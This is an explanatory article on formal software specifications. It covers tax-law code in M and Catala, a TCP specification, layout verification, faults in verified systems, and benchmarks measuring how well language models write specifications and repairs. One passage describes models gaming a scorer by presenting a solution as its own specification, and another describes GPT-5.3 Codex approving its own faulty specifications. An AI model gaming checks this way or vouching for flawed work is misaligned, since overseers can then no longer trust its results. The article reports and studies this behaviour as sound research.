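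The team also tested whether lawyers can review such code. Eighteen French law students with no programming experience read part of it, in which the team had deliberately changed an "at most" to an "at least". After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of those seven had spotted the error, but the other five were ready to certify faulty code. That is no better than one would expect from the experiment with temporal logic and capture the flag. Merigoux and colleagues call the result very encouraging after a two-hour course, though they admit that the study was not rigorous.

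### The program behind French income tax

The French tax authority calculates income tax with a program in M, a language it designed in 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, count 92,000 lines of M in the 2018 version. Another 35,000 lines of C run the M rules several times when a calculation involves returns from different years. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages. At 40 lines a page, that would be 140,000 lines, slightly more than the program's 127,000, but the tax code also covers other taxes. The part about income tax must be shorter than the program, though hardly by the factor of 100 found with TimSort.

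M also shows how much a list of rules depends on the language it is in. One rule rejects a tax return on which somebody has ticked both "single" and "married":

```
if V_0AC + V_0AM + 0 > 1 then error A031
```

Each of the two variables is 1 if its box is ticked. M treats a blank entry as "undefined", and multiplying by an undefined value makes the whole product undefined. Adding zero prevents this by turning the undefined value into a number. Anyone who misread such details would have calculated the wrong tax even with the correct rules. The team took more than a year to work them out, first by typing made-up households into the official online simulator, and later by reading the source code of the authority's compiler in its offices.

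The rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of law and various executive orders, have been written in both Catala and Python. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, again including the text of the law. The Python version, part of a free simulator of French taxes and benefits called OpenFisca, has 365 lines. If the Catala text counts as the specification, the ratio of program length to specification length is only 0.24, although it would rise if one could subtract the text of the law.

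OpenFisca's Python version was also wrong. Wealthier families receive less, but an article exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income limit, and the programmers had overlooked this exemption. The Catala team found the error by comparing the two programs, and OpenFisca then corrected it.

### TCP: a specification written afterwards

Legislators publish tax law, but the rules of TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email, are only partly written down. TCP delivers a reliable stream of bytes over a network that can lose or reorder data. Programs use it through the sockets interface, a set of functions such as `socket`, `listen` and `close`. The English documents that describe TCP are ambiguous and incomplete, and Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues conclude in *Engineering with Logic* that the real standard is whatever the common implementations do.

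A new implementation of TCP has to communicate with billions of machines that nobody can update all at once, so a specification that described a cleaner protocol would be useless to programmers. Bishop and colleagues wrote theirs to fit existing systems, drafting it from the English documents, the source code of two implementations and some informal tests. They then recorded several thousand traces on FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP. Each trace is a log of what a computer sent, received and returned to its programs. A checker determined whether the specification allowed each trace. If it didn't, the team either changed the specification or classified the behaviour as a bug.

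The specification has to allow many behaviours, because the implementations differ and even one machine can respond differently each time. For example, a program that calls `socket` receives a number by which it can refer to the new connection:

```
ensures: the returned number was not in use before the call
ensures: the number now refers to the new socket
```

Unix systems normally return the next free number, while Windows may return another. Both behaviors satisfy the specification, but one would be wrong if a single program were used as the specification.

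Checking a trace is hard when a machine makes a choice that becomes visible only many steps later. For example, it may pick a sequence number, which TCP uses to keep data in order, before sending anything that contains it. The checker treats the number as an unknown and collects conditions on it as the trace goes on. If the conditions contradict each other, the checker goes back and tries another explanation. Because the checker runs inside the theorem prover HOL4, accepting a trace also proves that the specification allows it.

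The specification allowed 2,526 of 2,603 traces for UDP, a simpler protocol, and 1,004 of 1,095 for TCP, where the team concentrated on FreeBSD. The checker or the tests caused 48 of the 91 TCP failures, and 20 known problems in the specification, which the team had no time to fix, caused the other 43.

A specification that allowed everything would produce even better figures than these. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show whether their specification allows too much, since any reasonable specification must allow more than a single implementation does. It was at least strict enough to help them find about 30 oddities. In FreeBSD, for instance, a program could call `listen`, which waits for incoming connections, on a socket in any state, even in the middle of a connection.

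The specification has 25,800 lines, or 386 pages in print. Two thirds of it is comments, which leaves about 8,600 lines of logic. The BSD implementation, from which FreeBSD's descends, has around 20,000 lines of C, so it is about 2.3 times as long as the specification without its comments and 0.8 times as long as the specification with them. About 260 lines of the specification exist only because the three operating systems differ. The project took about 11 person-years, much of it spent on tools.

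Some protocols need much less specification than TCP. Bishop and colleagues mention an earlier team's work on RIP, a protocol for finding routes through a network. RIP's English standard was precise enough to support a correctness proof with almost no changes, and the formal model was about 50 times smaller than the one for TCP. Much of the TCP specification comes from decades of history rather than from the requirements of a reliable byte stream.

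### Web pages and specifications at several levels

Bishop and colleagues wrote a second specification, which describes a connection as it appears to the programs at either end. It replaces the individual messages with two streams of bytes, one in each direction. Panchekha, a computer scientist who works on web page layout, argues that most programs have many specifications like this, at different levels, and that having a single one for the whole program is unusual.

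One of his examples is the software for a machine at the University of Washington that treats cancer with neutron beams. It is possible to prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, which is part of the designers' plan for treating patients. Nobody can prove that the machine cures cancer, and whether the plan works is a medical question.

At the highest level, a web page should be attractive and easy to use, and nobody knows how to formalise that. A designer works towards it by choosing two columns and a footer, then three columns of links in the footer, and finally a particular shade of blue. Each decision is a specification for the next, more detailed one. People can formalise many of the lower levels, even if the top one remains a matter of taste.

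Layout has plenty of properties worth checking, because a page looks different in every window size and font. A designer can look at only a few combinations. One might instead want to prove something like this:

```
requires: the window is 800 to 1,920 pixels wide
requires: the reader's text size is 16 to 32 pixels
ensures:  no two pieces of text overlap
```

Panchekha's thesis, *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout*, introduces Visual Logic, a notation for layout properties, and VizAssert, a tool that verifies them automatically. Tools that analyse a whole page at once could not handle large pages. *Modular verification of web page layout* (Panchekha, Ernst and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides a page into components, such as a menu or a footer, and gives each its own specification.

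The property above takes three lines, but proving it also requires a description of how browsers place text and boxes. The thesis formalises a large part of these layout rules. They are another long list of human decisions, but somebody has to formalise them only once for all web pages, as with the processor model in OSS-Verify. The property also covers only a small part of what makes a page correct, since a blank page satisfies it.

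### Too long, or impossible?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) contrasts algorithms, whose specifications are short and stay the same for centuries, with real systems. It describes the specifications of real systems as immense, often "of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves", and as changing daily or hourly. Its extreme example is the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. Any specification of the payroll has to list all those rates, and so does the program.

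"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was wrong to claim that verifying a system big enough for real work was basically impossible, and that proofs would be worthless because nobody would read them. People have since verified a kernel and a compiler, and software checks the proofs so that people don't have to read them.

Their claim about length has held up much better. The seL4 kernel is 1.8 times as long as its abstract specification, and the figures for TCP are similar. French payrolls have also remained difficult. The army's payroll has 174 kinds of bonus. According to the Catala paper, the state scrapped the army's payroll software after three attempts to modernise it, during which one family received a payment of three cents.

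De Millo and colleagues also argue that a proof is worth something only if people derived the specification and the program independently. In practice, programmers change each after looking at the other. The argument seems too strong, because a proof without that independence is still valid and still catches slips in the code. But it is likely to miss misunderstandings, since the same ones are probably in both the specification and the program. This is a serious limitation for a tax program. If the person who writes the formal rules and the person who writes the code both overlook an article about overseas territories, the proof will succeed despite the omission.

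*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, argues that most software has no precise and coherent specification and that writing one is probably impossible. According to the essay, verifying GCC would be absurdly expensive, but researchers know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. The essay argues that no budget would be enough to verify a web browser, because nobody can state what to prove.

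The main evidence comes from PDF, a document format that Galois spent several years trying to formalise. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but users blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. Most of the files in one large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois's formal specification ended up matching neither what PDF readers do nor what people thought they should do. Specifications were just as hard to get from ordinary clients, who might produce two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois found that the system violated the specification, they might reply that this didn't matter or that they had changed that part six months ago.

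The essay lists five traits of useful specifications: simple mathematics, ease of reasoning, a clear boundary around the system, broad agreement, and stability when the system changes. Tax law lacks simple mathematics, and it lacks stability because the rules can change every year. It can still be formalized because somebody has the authority to settle open questions. For example, Section 121 left the length of a year open, and a regulation defined it. No one has such authority over PDF readers. TCP is somewhere in between. Bishop and colleagues could describe what the existing systems do, but they had no way to decide which was right where FreeBSD and Linux differ. The length of a specification may therefore matter less than whether anybody can decide what belongs in it.

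### Properties that don't repeat the rules

Galois accepts that partial specifications are useful, and Panchekha's approach depends on them. For tax law, some take no effort to write. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a made-up income tax with a general rate of 20%, reduced to 10% for households earning at most $10,000 and to 15% for those with three or more children. A household with $8,000 and three children qualifies for both exceptions, and the law doesn't specify which one applies.

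CUTECat is a tool that finds such households. It runs the program for one household, say with $8,000 and no children, and records every condition that the program tests. Then it reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find a household that fits, such as one with $8,000 and three children. Catala programs contain no loops, so the number of paths through them is finite. The tool looks for contradictory exceptions, cases that no rule covers, and crashes such as division by zero. These errors are the same for every law, like the crashes that OSS-Verify rules out, so nobody has to specify them for each law. For French housing benefits, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala including the law, CUTECat generated 186,390 test households in less than seven hours of computing time.

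The tool can't decide which rate the household with three children should pay. Other properties can help with that:

```
ensures: tax(income + 1, children) >= tax(income, children)
ensures: tax(income, children + 1) <= tax(income, children)
```

The first property requires that tax never fall when income rises, and the second requires that another child never increase the tax. If the 15% rate took priority, a third child would increase the tax on an income of $8,000 from $800 to $1,200, which violates the second property. If the 10% rate took priority, both properties would hold. These two one-line properties can therefore expose a bad choice between the rates, even though neither property contains any of them.

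But legislators do not always want such properties to hold. The US earned income tax credit grows with earnings for the lowest-paid workers, so the tax they owe, which can be negative, falls as they earn more. Congress intended this to encourage work. The first property would need an exception for the credit, and with enough exceptions it would simply restate the law.

A stricter property would be that earning more never leaves a household worse off after tax. The made-up tax violates it, because a household without children keeps $9,000 of a $10,000 income but only $8,000.80 of a $10,001 income. Such a violation may be a mistake in the program or the law, or something legislators knew about and accepted. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko planned to search the French income tax for households that lose an excessive share of any extra income, since such cases might raise legal questions.

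A program that always returned zero would have all three properties. Checking them would not have exposed OpenFisca's error either, because a benefit is just as reasonable with an income limit in overseas territories as without one. Only somebody who knew about the article could tell that OpenFisca was wrong.

### One set of rules, several programs

Even if a complete specification has to repeat the rules, people don't have to rewrite them for each programming language. Compilers can turn a single Catala text into programs in several languages. A new compiler by Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko does something similar for the French tax authority's rules, which are written in M. It passed all the official tests its developers had. It can produce C or Python, and it can leave out whatever a particular program doesn't need. The full 2018 calculation takes 129,683 instructions, while a version that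 needs only a couple's marital status and two salaries, and returns only the income tax, takes 553.

Here the specification is the program, as Hehner thought it could be, so only the compiler has to be proved correct. The Catala team proved the most delicate step of their compiler, which is about 100 lines of code. The proof took a month and 3,500 lines in the verification language F*, and it covers only part of Catala.

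Most of the work is translating the law and keeping the translation up to date. A summary for the programming conference ECOOP (2026) notes that tax and benefit programs can change every year and remain in use for decades. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) presents a benchmark of how well language models do this translation.

Programs generated from the same statement of the rules can share its errors, which follows from what De Millo and colleagues wrote about independence. The error in OpenFisca was found because two teams had translated the same 27 articles separately. If both programs had come from one Catala text that missed the article about overseas territories, they would have agreed with each other and both been wrong. The TCP specification has less of this problem because it is used to check implementations that other people wrote,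 not to generate them. Tax authorities can get a similar check from lawyers who work out the tax for sample households by hand. The French authority's lawyers do this every year, but Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko could extract only 476 usable cases from those tests, for a program with 2,459 possible inputs.

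## Repairs to real software: can language models write the specification?

A tax program implements a statute, but someone who repairs ordinary software usually has only a bug report of a few paragraphs to work from. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test for language models, collects 500 such reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

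*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification, and a repair that provably meets it, to each of the 500 reports. It then tests whether Claude Opus 4.8 repairs software better when it has a specification, and whether the model can write one itself.

### A histogram with its top cut off

One report concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. For one style of histogram, the vertical axis did not stretch to fit the whole shape. To decide how much room a shape needs, matplotlib computes its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. Here it used a simplified outline that omits some of the shape's points. This is a shortened version of the specification and the repair:

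```
SPECIFICATION                       IMPLEMENTATION

if verts is empty: result = none    pts = sample(verts, keep_all)
otherwise:                          if pts is empty: return none
  for every (x, y) in verts:        xmin, ymin = pts[0]
    xmin <= x <= xmax               xmax, ymax = pts[0]
    ymin <= y <= ymax               for each (x, y) in pts:
  some point has x = xmin             if x < xmin: xmin = x
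  some point has x = xmax             if x > xmax: xmax = x
  some point has y = ymin             if y < ymin: ymin = y
  some point has y = ymax             if y > ymax: ymax = y
                                    return xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax
```

This is the specification of the largest number in a list, applied to the four sides of a box. Every point must lie inside the box, and each side must touch a point. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, 9) and (2, 0), and the simplified outline omits the middle one. The old code then returns a box of height zero, which violates the specification because (1, 9) lies outside the box.

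The specification is about as long as the repair. It also relies on an assumption about `sample`, a function that the repair calls but doesn't change. Verifying every such function, and everything those functions call, would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues state the properties the proof relies on as axioms. Here the axiom is that `sample`, when told to keep all points, returns exactly the points it received. Axioms belong to the trusted base. Ma and colleagues tested them by running the real functions, and none of 25.7 million observations contradicted an axiom.

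The proof is about the program on the right, which is written in Lean, but matplotlib is written in Python. A separate Python patch makes the same change to matplotlib. Language models compared the patch with the Lean program step by step, and a test program ran a Python translation of the Lean program against the repaired matplotlib function on generated inputs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the two versions match. The Lean program uses exact fractions, while matplotlib uses floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers include a special value, "not a number", that is neither larger nor smaller than any other, and the specification doesn't cover it.

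### How to test a specification

Language models wrote the 500 specifications with access to the official repair and the hidden tests. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks.

The repaired program had to meet the specification, and the old, faulty program had to fail it, because a specification that both programs met would not describe the bug. Next, a tool made small changes to the repaired program, one at a time, and the verifier had to reject most of the altered versions. In the example, a good specification rejects a change from `x < xmin` to `x > xmin`, which breaks the program, but accepts a change to `x <= xmin`, which doesn't affect the result. Ma and colleagues therefore required only 80% of the altered versions to fail, and 99% did.

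Other language models, which had not seen the official repair, then tried to show that the specification was too strict, by finding correct behaviour that it ruled out, or too weak, by writing faulty programs that satisfied it. An attempt counted only if running the verifier or the project's own code confirmed it. After each success, the specification was revised and the attempt became a permanent test. The 500 reports now come with 16,118 sample programs, each labelled with the verdict it should get.

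Running all such programs, including those for a second set of reports, took 87 hours of computing time, ten times as long as verifying the specified repairs. Judging whether a specification matches what the report's author wanted still depends on language models and on checking some of the results by hand.

### One line of code, four specifications

Ma and colleagues wrote four specifications for each report. Three are formal, written for Nagini (a verifier for Python), Velvet (a small language inside Lean) and Lean itself. The fourth is in structured English, where most sentences follow patterns such as "when this happens, the function shall do that".

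The four specifications can differ a great deal. In one case, the web framework Django deleted a record from the database but left the record's identifier on the copy in memory. The repair is a single line. The Velvet specification is three lines, and requires the program to clear the identifier and report the right number of deleted rows. The Nagini version also requires that the program send exactly one deletion request, and that it leave the copy unchanged if the database refuses. The English version has 13 requirements. One of them, that clearing the identifier must not cause another database query, is not in any of the formal versions. All four passed the checks, even though a program could satisfy one without satisfying another.

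Specifications are long compared with repairs of this size. The median official repair adds four lines and removes two. In the Nagini versions, the specification averages 28.8 lines and the program 21.1, although the specification count probably includes loop invariants. A repair changes one detail of a function, but the specification has to describe what the whole function does.

Larger repairs look better by this measure. Ma and colleagues also specified 266 reports from SWE-bench Pro, whose official repairs change about ten times as many lines. These specifications cover slightly fewer functions on average, because a large repair often spreads one change in behaviour over many places in the code. But 22 of the 266 reports had no usable formal specification. In 16 of these, the repair only renamed code or moved it to another file. The specifications state which values a function computes,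 so the old and new code satisfy the same one.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without a specification

| What the model received, besides the report | Repairs that passed the hidden tests (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 85.0 |
| A verifier, and the request to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6 |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2 |
| A vetted formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2 |
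| Vetted requirements in structured English | 97.8 |

(Ranges cover the three formal languages.)

Passing the tests did not guarantee that a repair was correct. A language model searched for inputs on which each repair that passed behaved differently from the official one. Only 58.2% of the 500 repairs passed both the tests and this search, 26.8 points fewer than passed the tests alone. Ma and colleagues describe this difference as about a quarter of the repairs that passed the tests, but it is about a quarter of all 500 and nearly a third of those that passed. Some of the repairs that failed the search may still be correct, because a bug report can allow more than one behaviour.

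A good specification raised the success rate from 85% to an average of about 95%. Roughly three of those ten points came from learning which functions to change. Much of the rest may come from extra information, since whoever wrote the specification had seen the official repair. The English requirements helped even more, so the notation can't explain the gain.

Another advantage of the formal versions is that a verifier can check the result. Under a stricter rule, the model also had to write a version of its repair that the verifier accepted, and a panel of language models had to agree that this version did the same thing as the repair. Between 93.6% and 95.0% still succeeded. For repairs made from the English requirements, a search for counterexamples lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 80.0%. These numbers don't measure exactly how much a proof is worth, because a proof covers only what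 the specification states, whereas the search can find any difference from the official repair.

When Claude had to write the specification itself, it repaired no more bugs than before. Most of these repairs also passed the stricter rule, but the proof only had to match Claude's own specification, which could be too weak.

Ma and colleagues therefore separately tested how well the model could write specifications. They gave it the report and the code, asked only for a specification and a program that met it, and had a panel of three language models review the result. On average, 56% of the specifications passed. Very few were too weak about the functions they described, and 13% were too strict. The most common fault by far was leaving out part of what the report required, which happened in 42% of cases. For example, if a report described a fault in saving and loading a file, a specification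 might correctly describe saving but omit loading.

Some repairs succeeded despite a poor specification. In a separate comparison, the panel rejected half of the specifications that Claude wrote alongside successful repairs, and 92% of those it wrote alongside failed ones. That difference doesn't prove that a better specification would have made the failed repairs succeed, because a report that is hard to understand makes both the specification and the repair harder to write.

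### Programming puzzles

Competitive-programming puzzles allow a cleaner comparison between writing programs and writing specifications, because their descriptions are meant to be complete and each usually asks for a single function.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 of them from the websites LeetCode and Codeforces. Their specifications are for Verus, with a median length of 26 lines, compared with 33 for the programs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, did something similar in Lean with newer models. They also used Verina, an older set of 189 problems. These are some of the success rates on the first attempt:

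| Problems | Model | Program (%) | Specification (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 57.2 |
| VeriContest | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 27.2 |
| VeriContest | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 22.6 |
| VeriContest | Qwen 3.6 | 82.5 | 0.4 |
| AuXSpec | Claude Opus 5 | 93.0 | 57.7 |
| AuXSpec | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 29.8 |
| Verina | Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| Verina | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.3 | 42.1 |

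On the first two sets, every model in the table writes programs much more reliably than specifications, even though the specifications in VeriContest are slightly shorter than the programs. Specifications are therefore not always easier for these models to write, although they are on Verina.

People also make mistakes when they specify these puzzles. One puzzle is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number isn't there. Xie and colleagues' first specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted the answer −9, −8. Tests exposed 60 such gaps in specifications that experts had already reviewed.

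Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found a good source of tests for this purpose. Contestants on Codeforces can attack each other's programs by submitting an input that they expect to cause a failure. Such an attack, called a hack, may provide an unusual but valid input, an invalid one, or a wrong answer that a real program gave. Agarwal and colleagues ran model-written specifications for 581 problems on hacks and official tests. They illustrate the possible faults with a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list:

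| Fault | What the specification does |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Rejects the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 because it contains repeats |
| Precondition too weak | Accepts 3, 2, 3, which isn't sorted |
| Postcondition too strict | Rejects the answer −1 for a number that isn't in the list |
| Postcondition too weak | Accepts any position of 20 in the first list, not only the first |

(Ma and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict, while Agarwal and colleagues call it "sound" if it isn't too weak.)

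The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the panels in SWE-Proof, although their members could run programs to support their objections.

### Why do models find specifications harder?

Part of the gap arises because specifications are scored more strictly than programs. A program in VeriContest passes if it gives the right answer on about 250 inputs, each within a second. A specification has to accept those answers, reject more than 2,000 wrong ones, and have a precondition equivalent to the official one. For the puzzle about positions in a list, a specification that omitted LeetCode's limit of 100,000 elements would fail, though few users would miss it. In Agarwal and colleagues'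 results, GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 77% of the problems, but they also rejected every wrong answer and invalid input for only 58%.

Programs also do worse when the scoring is stricter. In SWE-Proof, 58% of Claude's repairs survived the search for counterexamples, and 56% of its specifications passed their review. The two reviews looked for different things, so the similar rates may be a coincidence. Still, the result for repairs suggests that ordinary tests make code look better than it is.

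The scoring can also be wrong. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for the Verina problems in four ways. Their testing software recorded 469 specifications as not passing, but it had reported an error in 357 of these cases. One specification, for removing duplicates from a list and sorting it, got zero on every test. It appears to be correct, but Lean could not evaluate its conditions automatically.

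Official specifications contain errors too. Nair and colleagues found one for the area of a triangle with base a and height h that groups its conditions wrongly:

```
INTENDED                                OFFICIAL

if a = 0:  result = 0                   if a = 0:
if a != 0: 2 * result / a = h               result = 0, and

if a != 0: 2 * result / a = h
```

The official version requires nothing unless the base is zero, so it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The model's specification correctly requires half the base times the height, but a comparison with the official version would count it as a failure.

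Unfamiliar notation is probably a larger factor. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 22.6% in VeriContest, where it had one example and one attempt. It scored 77.8% in Agarwal and colleagues' test, where it also wrote specifications for Verus but had the documentation, could try out drafts on sample cases, and could work for up to 75 minutes. The problems and the scoring also differ, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. In VeriContest, when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct specification in addition to the puzzle's description, its success rate at writing the program fell from 97.5% to 84.5%. Notation may have contributed to this drop, since a common mistake among the models was to copy number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program, which then didn't compile.

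Agarwal and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model could solve 153 of them in Python, so it had evidently understood those problems.

Models are also trained on far fewer specifications than programs, and Wang and colleagues show how much additional training can help. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, initially wrote an acceptable Lean specification at the first attempt for 0.2% of the problems. Training on 19,492 worked examples of specifications, programs and corrections raised this to 10.1%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new problems and receives a score for each attempt, then raised it to 58.6%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's rate.

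A model can pass every test by writing a solution to the puzzle and calling it a specification. This shortcut makes any program correct by definition, so Wang and colleagues gave such an answer 0.1 points out of 1, less than they gave an honest attempt that failed the tests.

The same kinds of tests and language-model judges scored the models in training and in the final evaluation, which may have favoured the trained model. Two authors therefore reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and found 90 correct. The other ten all described the valid inputs incorrectly. The small model also improved from 2.0% to 73.7% on Verina, which has its own scoring. Its Lean programs improved a great deal as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to specify and how much from learning Lean.

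Notation can't explain everything, because Claude Opus 5 wrote both its programs and its specifications in Lean, and its programs were still far better on Wang and colleagues' own problems. On Verina its specifications were better, and it is unclear why. At least for puzzles, the evidence points more to lack of practice and strict scoring than to any deep obstacle.

Practice on more puzzles may not teach models to specify repairs to real software. In SWE-Proof, Claude's specifications failed mostly because they covered too little, and a puzzle about one function gives no practice in deciding which parts of a large program a bug report concerns. Larger repairs don't come with longer bug reports, either. The reports in SWE-bench Pro call for ten times as much change as those in SWE-bench Verified, but are about the same length, at around 1,200 characters.

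### Asking the user

Sometimes a bug report doesn't contain the answer. One report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, concerned a function that returns a list of thresholds. Its author suggested limiting the thresholds to at most 1. The official repair instead makes the first threshold infinite, and the hidden test requires that value. No one could have derived this from the report, however good at formal logic. For some of the 500 reports, including this one, Ma and colleagues had to let the specification include a detail that the model could not have known.

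Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so tools should help users decide. He calls turning an informal request into statements that a computer can check "intent formalization". These statements can range from a few examples to a complete specification. TiCoder, the tool that asks developers about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, works at the simple end of this range. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeated elements. A scikit-learn developer could have settled the question about thresholds just as quickly, without reading a formula.

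Partial specifications can help too. In one study that Lahiri cites, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in Java projects. Lahiri suggests looking for rules that cover a whole module, such as that a stream's position never exceeds its length. One such rule can replace hundreds of statements about individual functions, which leaves the user less to review.

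Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) introduces a tool in which one language model does this without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. Using a model for the comparison makes sense because English versions did not help the people who judged specifications for capture the flag, but a model can also miss errors.

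Lahiri acknowledges that TiCoder's method takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code, because it depends on generating many plausible programs. It also has trouble with the most common fault in SWE-Proof. If none of the programs repairs the loading of a file, they all behave alike there, so TiCoder has no basis for generating a question about it.

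## Proofs of the wrong statement, and how to detect them

A proof can be valid and the software still wrong if the specification omits or misstates what people wanted. Experts made this mistake long before language models wrote specifications.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives when one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had verified them: IronFleet, in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, in Coq. The team read the code and ran it while a tool duplicated network messages, interrupted writes to disk and made system calls fail. They found 16 faults:

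| Origin | Faults | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |

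The team searched for more than eight months, and none of the faults they found was in a protocol. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. As with lean-zip and CompCert, the faults were in what surrounded the proof. Here, nearly all of them were in a few hundred lines at its edge.

Most of the 11 faults in the connecting code came from a wrong assumption about the outside world. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never repeats a message, but its code sent messages over UDP, which can repeat them. Suppose Alice stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads the request and stores "Reply". If the network then delivers Alice's first message again, Carol can see Bob's reply next to "NA" instead of "Request". Chapar was supposed to prevent this. Its developers correctly answered that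 the guarantee holds whenever the network meets the stated assumptions, but their own code used UDP, which does not meet them.

The fault in IronFleet's specification also involves repetition. A client that gets no answer resends its request, so the same request can arrive twice. IronFleet's code discards the second copy, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and Dafny still accepted the program. They also proved, from the specification alone, that a counter could reach any value after a single request to change it.

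IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. In their view, the kind of consistency they had promised does not include carrying out each request exactly once, and applications can filter out duplicate requests themselves. That is a defensible design, but a programmer who expected the usual behaviour could build a payment system on IronFleet that might pay twice. The developers added a comment to the code explaining what the specification does not cover.

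The other specification fault was in a sample program for Chapar, which was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post about a photo can also see the photo:

```
if post = "Uploaded":
    photo = get("Photo")
    check: post is not empty      (intended: photo is not empty)
```

The check can never fail, because the program only reaches it when the post contains the word "Uploaded".

The bug in the build tool was the most alarming, because it made IronFleet's verifier accept every program, even one that asserted "false". The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. Dafny then printed one message reporting zero errors and another reporting the crash, but the build tool read only the first. Anyone can detect this kind of bug with almost no effort by occasionally giving the verifier a false statement and checking that it reports an error.

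### Amazon's specifications

Amazon's C library aws-c-common provides basic data structures for much of the company's other software, including encryption tools. Engineers there wrote specifications in C, in the style of unit tests, and verified them with CBMC, a tool that covers all inputs up to a size limit. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these proofs to other tools, mainly SeaHorn (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They report no new bugs in the library, although they list a function whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. They also found several errors in the specifications, some of them at least two years old.

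One faulty specification concerned buffers, which have an address, a capacity and a length in use. The address may be empty only if the capacity is zero, but the specification said "length" instead of "capacity". This made it too weak, so every correct buffer still satisfied it and no test failed. The team found the error when they allowed memory requests to fail, which the earlier proofs had not properly taken into account. Their report led Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review found many similar problems.

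Another error was in the specification of a multiplication function that reports when a result is too large for 64 bits. The specification tested whether a + b was too large instead of a × b. To save computing time, the engineers had allowed only two values of a, zero and the largest 64-bit number, and the wrong test happens to work for those two. SeaHorn was fast enough to consider every value and found a counterexample. For instance, 2⁴⁰ × 2⁴⁰ is too large, but 2⁴⁰ + 2⁴⁰ is not. Amazon's correction arguably created a new problem. The specification now calls a multiplication check built into CBMC, and so does the function when engineers compile the library for CBMC. CBMC therefore compares the check with itself and never examines the code that customers run.

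In a third case, somebody had written "and" where "or" was needed, which produced a condition like this one:

```
if a < b - 5 and a >= b + 5:
    check: c > 0
```

No numbers satisfy the condition, so the program never reaches the check, and a verifier would accept any check there. CBMC's coverage report had shown that the check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. SeaHorn found the problem through vacuity detection, which looks for checks that no execution can reach. The method is automatic, but it raises false alarms when the compiler duplicates code, and it can miss an unreachable check that the compiler has already deleted. It does not flag a reachable check that is too weak, though it led the team to the buffer error indirectly. Some checks were unreachable as long as memory requests always succeeded, so the team let them fail.

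An impossible precondition has the same effect as an unreachable check. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a language model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim was true because no x could make it false.

### 99.1% accepted, 1.9% tied to a specification

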